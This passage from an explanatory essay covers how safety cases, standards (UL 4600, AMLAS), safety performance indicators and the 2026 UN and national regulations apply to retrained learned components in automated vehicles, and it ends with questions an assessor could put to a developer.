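Now suppose the developer retrains the detector and retunes the planner. In simulation, failures fall to 1 in 1,250. But the car also passes parked vehicles a little faster, so it now has to react to a pedestrian every 80 hours. The checker's sensor also misses a larger share of the people whom the new detector misses, so the checker now prevents only 17 in 20 collisions. The car would still fail once every 1,250 × 80 = 100,000 hours, but 3 in 20 failures now get past the checker. That results in one collision about every 670,000 hours, so the top claim is no longer true.

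An assessor who updated only the simulation result would calculate one collision every 2.5 million hours and conclude that the car had improved. Lee and colleagues observe that in traditional engineering a safety justification largely settles until the next design change. For a fleet that gets a new release every six weeks, that would be six weeks at most. They propose linking claims to live measurements so that engineers keep the case up to date, although their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders.

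### UL 4600 and AMLAS

The American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, in 2020. Philip Koopman, the critic of Waymo's quick fixes, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to show how the case deals with them or explain why they don't apply. It doesn't set a crash rate or prescribe particular tests.

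For learned components, UL 4600 requires the developer to argue that the network's design and training suit its task, that the data are adequate, and that the network tolerates variation in its inputs. The developer must also argue that changes to learned behaviour after deployment, including those from retraining, don't compromise safety.

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York provide a more detailed procedure in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as AMLAS. It covers one learned component at a time, in six stages:

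1. Define the component's task, its operating conditions and the system safety requirements that it has to help meet.
2. Turn those requirements into measurable ones for performance and robustness.
3. Specify what the data must contain, then collect and check them.
4. Train the model, and justify the choice of model and settings.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers haven't used.
6. Integrate it into the vehicle, test it there, and check that the assumptions hold in use.

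Each stage has an argument template that engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The second stage might require a pedestrian detector to find people in wheelchairs as reliably as people on foot. The third would then specify how many wheelchair users the images must show, at which distances and in what light. Reviewers can then check this written list for missing groups.

A team that retrains the detector on the same data has to repeat the last three stages, or go back to the third if it adds data. AMLAS is written mainly for networks trained on labelled examples before deployment, so it suits a detector better than a planner trained by trial and error in a simulator. It also takes the system's safety requirements as given, so the maximum miss rate has to come from another source, as with ISO/PAS 8800.

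### Safety performance indicators

Someone has to keep checking a safety case's assumptions after release, using measurements that UL 4600 calls safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI combines a measured quantity with a threshold and is linked to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

In the invented case, one SPI could be the weekly number of pedestrians the cars have to react to. The fleet drives about 133,000 hours a week, so it should meet about 1,330 of them, give or take 37. After the retuning it would meet about 1,670, so a threshold of 1,450 would almost certainly reveal the change in the first week.

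Collisions would reveal it much later. In six weeks, the original release would hit an average of 0.4 pedestrians and the retuned one 1.2, so the retuned release would have a 30% chance of hitting nobody before the next one replaced it.

The other assumptions need different indicators. A checksum from every car shows whether the fleet is running the weights that the proof covers. For the checker, engineers can count how often its sensor reports an obstacle that the detector missed, and how often it misses one that the detector reported. For the simulator, they can compare how closely simulated and real cars pass pedestrians.

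An encounter count that relies on the car's own detector leaves out anyone the detector missed, so people or a slower, more accurate network must recheck some of the recordings. SPIs are also of little use if the developer can raise a threshold after the fleet has crossed it.

### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

Researchers have built safety cases for several learned driving components, including SMIRK, an emergency-braking system with a learned pedestrian detector. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) tried to build one for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions and a commentary.

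Passenger instructions create a new kind of hazard. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is walking behind it. The car should not reverse in that case, but it should follow the same instruction in an empty car park.

Yu and colleagues call their method RAISE. It starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) that covers five functions of the model, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as overtaking or reversing. They added "safe events" to the usual hazardous events, to describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. These are useful because a car that refused every instruction would avoid all the hazards of obeying one but be useless.

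They then wrote two argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Both break the claim down by driving situation. An algorithm fills in the templates from the hazard analysis and attaches evidence from the model's documentation to each lowest-level claim.

Yu and colleagues evaluated the templates in a single case study, building a safety case for SimLingo themselves. The case's top claim is that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe to use" within the CARLA simulator, with a camera as its sensor. The study shows that engineers can fill in the templates for a real model, but not that the resulting case is sound, because Yu and colleagues neither had independent assessors review it nor measured how often SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions.

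Yu and colleagues justify the claim about accepting safe instructions partly by the need to avoid too many of the simulator's penalty points on the way to the destination. Penalty points are the kind of proxy that developers tune against, and they don't measure harm on a real road. The algorithm searches for "suitable" evidence for every lowest-level claim and has no step for evidence that is missing or contradicts the claim, though Yu and colleagues expect the process to expose gaps.

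They leave several safety objectives to later work, including robustness to ambiguous or adversarial instructions, conflicts between the model's inputs, and the handling of uncertainty. Ambiguous instructions are a serious omission for this kind of car, because a passenger who says "go now" at a crosswalk may mean "before that woman steps out" or "after she has crossed". They also plan to add traceability and to try the method on other models.

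### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two sets with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and recognises approvals granted by other members. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) falls under a separate agreement that also includes the United States and China.

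UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and the UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) describe the main duties of a manufacturer:

- It must run an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the ADS.
- It must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its test methods are credible.
- It must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence.
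- It must monitor the cars in service and report on their performance, and the cars must record safety data.

According to a summary on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, a June amendment also requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

The rules have no general numerical pass mark. According to the March session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. According to the Department for Transport, the general standard is that an ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must also show that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

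Regulation 185 was still a draft on 30 July, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), although UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. It will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the member parties object within six months.

The GTR has been in the UN's registry since the vote in June. Twelve parties supported it, including the United States, China and the European Union, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The GTR doesn't bind a manufacturer until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start that process for all or part of the text, and to give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't.

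The UN's treatment of artificial intelligence is less settled. In December 2025, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA proposed clarifying the draft GTR's statement on the use of AI (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2025). A separate UN working group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles and plans to submit it in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A document on AI in automotive safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives the clearest position on retraining. Under this approach, regulated safety systems don't learn incrementally while in use. Retraining creates a new version, which needs new verification, validation and assessment before the manufacturer distributes it under UN Regulation No. 156, the existing rule on software updates. A manufacturer therefore can't argue that a retrained network is still the approved one. But the summary doesn't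 specify how much testing to repeat, and a manufacturer that releases a retrained version every six weeks would need eight or nine assessments a year.

In-service monitoring could catch some of what those assessments miss. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends using it to detect early when a car's responses differ from those expected of the system that passed, including after an over-the-air update. But retraining a network is meant to change some responses, so somebody has to separate the intended differences from the rest.

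### National regimes

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes through investigations and recalls. Some states, such as California, also require permits for driverless cars. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR, including whether it conflicts with existing US standards and how it would affect innovation. NHTSA also collects crash reports from companies that run automated vehicles, and has asked to keep collecting them for three years with lighter reporting requirements (NHTSA, 2026).

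China's delegation told the UN in January that the country's national regulation builds on the draft GTR but adds more specific provisions. China published the mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, and covers cars whether or not they need a person ready to take over.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the Chinese rules, for example, if the person fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop in its lane, and it must switch on its hazard lights. An inspector can test this on a track in an afternoon. Testing whether a car is as safe as a competent and careful driver is much harder, but a network could pass the stopping test and still fail to detect people in wheelchairs.

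Britain plans to add a second decision to type approval, in which the Secretary of State for Transport will decide whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally". The Secretary of State will also have to assess the fleet's performance every year. The European Union's approval rules include criteria for judging a manufacturer's safety concept and simulation results, and specify which data the manufacturer must report from cars in use.

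### Who checks the argument

A developer usually writes a safety case when it already wants to release the product, which encourages it to look for evidence that the product is safe. This bias can be fatal. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. A robotaxi company whose vehicles have driven 200 million miles could easily make the same assumption about its next release.

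Independent assessment is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, which Haddon-Cave criticised heavily. Independent assessment works better if the developer must also record counter-evidence. Safety engineers call a reason why a claim might be false a "defeater". For the claim that the checker prevents 19 in 20 collisions, one defeater is that engineers caused all 200 test failures deliberately, and real failures may be harder to catch. The developer must answer it with evidence or mark it as unresolved. Yu and colleagues cite several attempts to find defeaters with language models, which may help with the volume of work, though a model can't take account of a test result that the developer left out.

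Assessors also need access and skill. An assessor who receives only a summary can't tell how many candidate networks the developer discarded, or whether it had already used the test scenarios to guide tuning. In January, Switzerland asked whether the UN requirements for competent approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. Countries that recognise each other's approvals therefore depend on the competence of whichever authority the manufacturer chose.

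The most basic objection is that nobody has defined "unreasonable risk" or a "competent and careful" driver precisely enough to measure. The British law commissions considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault for an accident, and something safer than the average driver. Respondents to their consultation agreed only that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general. In a later government consultation, 56% supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it. Members of the public in workshops often found the phrase ambiguous, and tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics.

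Proposed UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers choose how to apply the benchmark and have them explain their method. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours or both, and no approach would be presumed better. Xiao and colleagues compared three driver models and found that they gave different results for which simulated crashes a careful driver would have avoided, so a manufacturer could choose the model that makes its car look best.

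A regulator could require each manufacturer to commit to its own numerical safety thresholds before it sees the test results, even if it is reasonable not to set one threshold for all manufacturers yet. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), prepared for the British government, recommended safety case reports over prescriptive approval because the technology was changing quickly and no standard assurance method existed. A legal limit on deaths per mile would also be impossible to check for a new release because a fleet would have to drive too far.

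In-service data can then show whether those numbers were right. This is the best check on an over-optimistic safety case, because the developer has less control over what happens on the road than over what it writes. But it only protects people if bad results lead to action. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed addition to the UN guidance states that manufacturers systematically analyse all occurrences after deployment, but that the analyses don't necessarily lead to corrective action. That is sensible for minor occurrences such as a scratched bumper, but the safety case should specify in advance how to respond when a safety threshold is crossed, for example by restricting the ODD or stopping the fleet.

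### Questions for an assessor

An assessor of a tuned system could ask the developer:

- Which release did each piece of evidence come from, and why does it still apply to the weights and settings now in the car?
- Did you fix the acceptance criterion and the SPI thresholds before or after you saw the results?
- How many candidate networks did you train, and which test scenarios did you use to choose between them?
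- What did the previous release do correctly that this one does not, and who decided that those regressions were acceptable?
- Which group of pedestrians does the detector miss most often, and how many examples is that figure based on?
- If you repeated the training with another random seed, how much would the results for that group change?
- Which sensors, labels and training data do the checker and the learned component share, and has the checker begun to intervene more often?
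- May I choose some scenarios that you haven't seen and run them on the exact release that you plan to install?
- What is the strongest evidence you found against your top claim, and what result would have made you cancel the release?
- Who can stop the fleet tonight if an SPI crosses its threshold?
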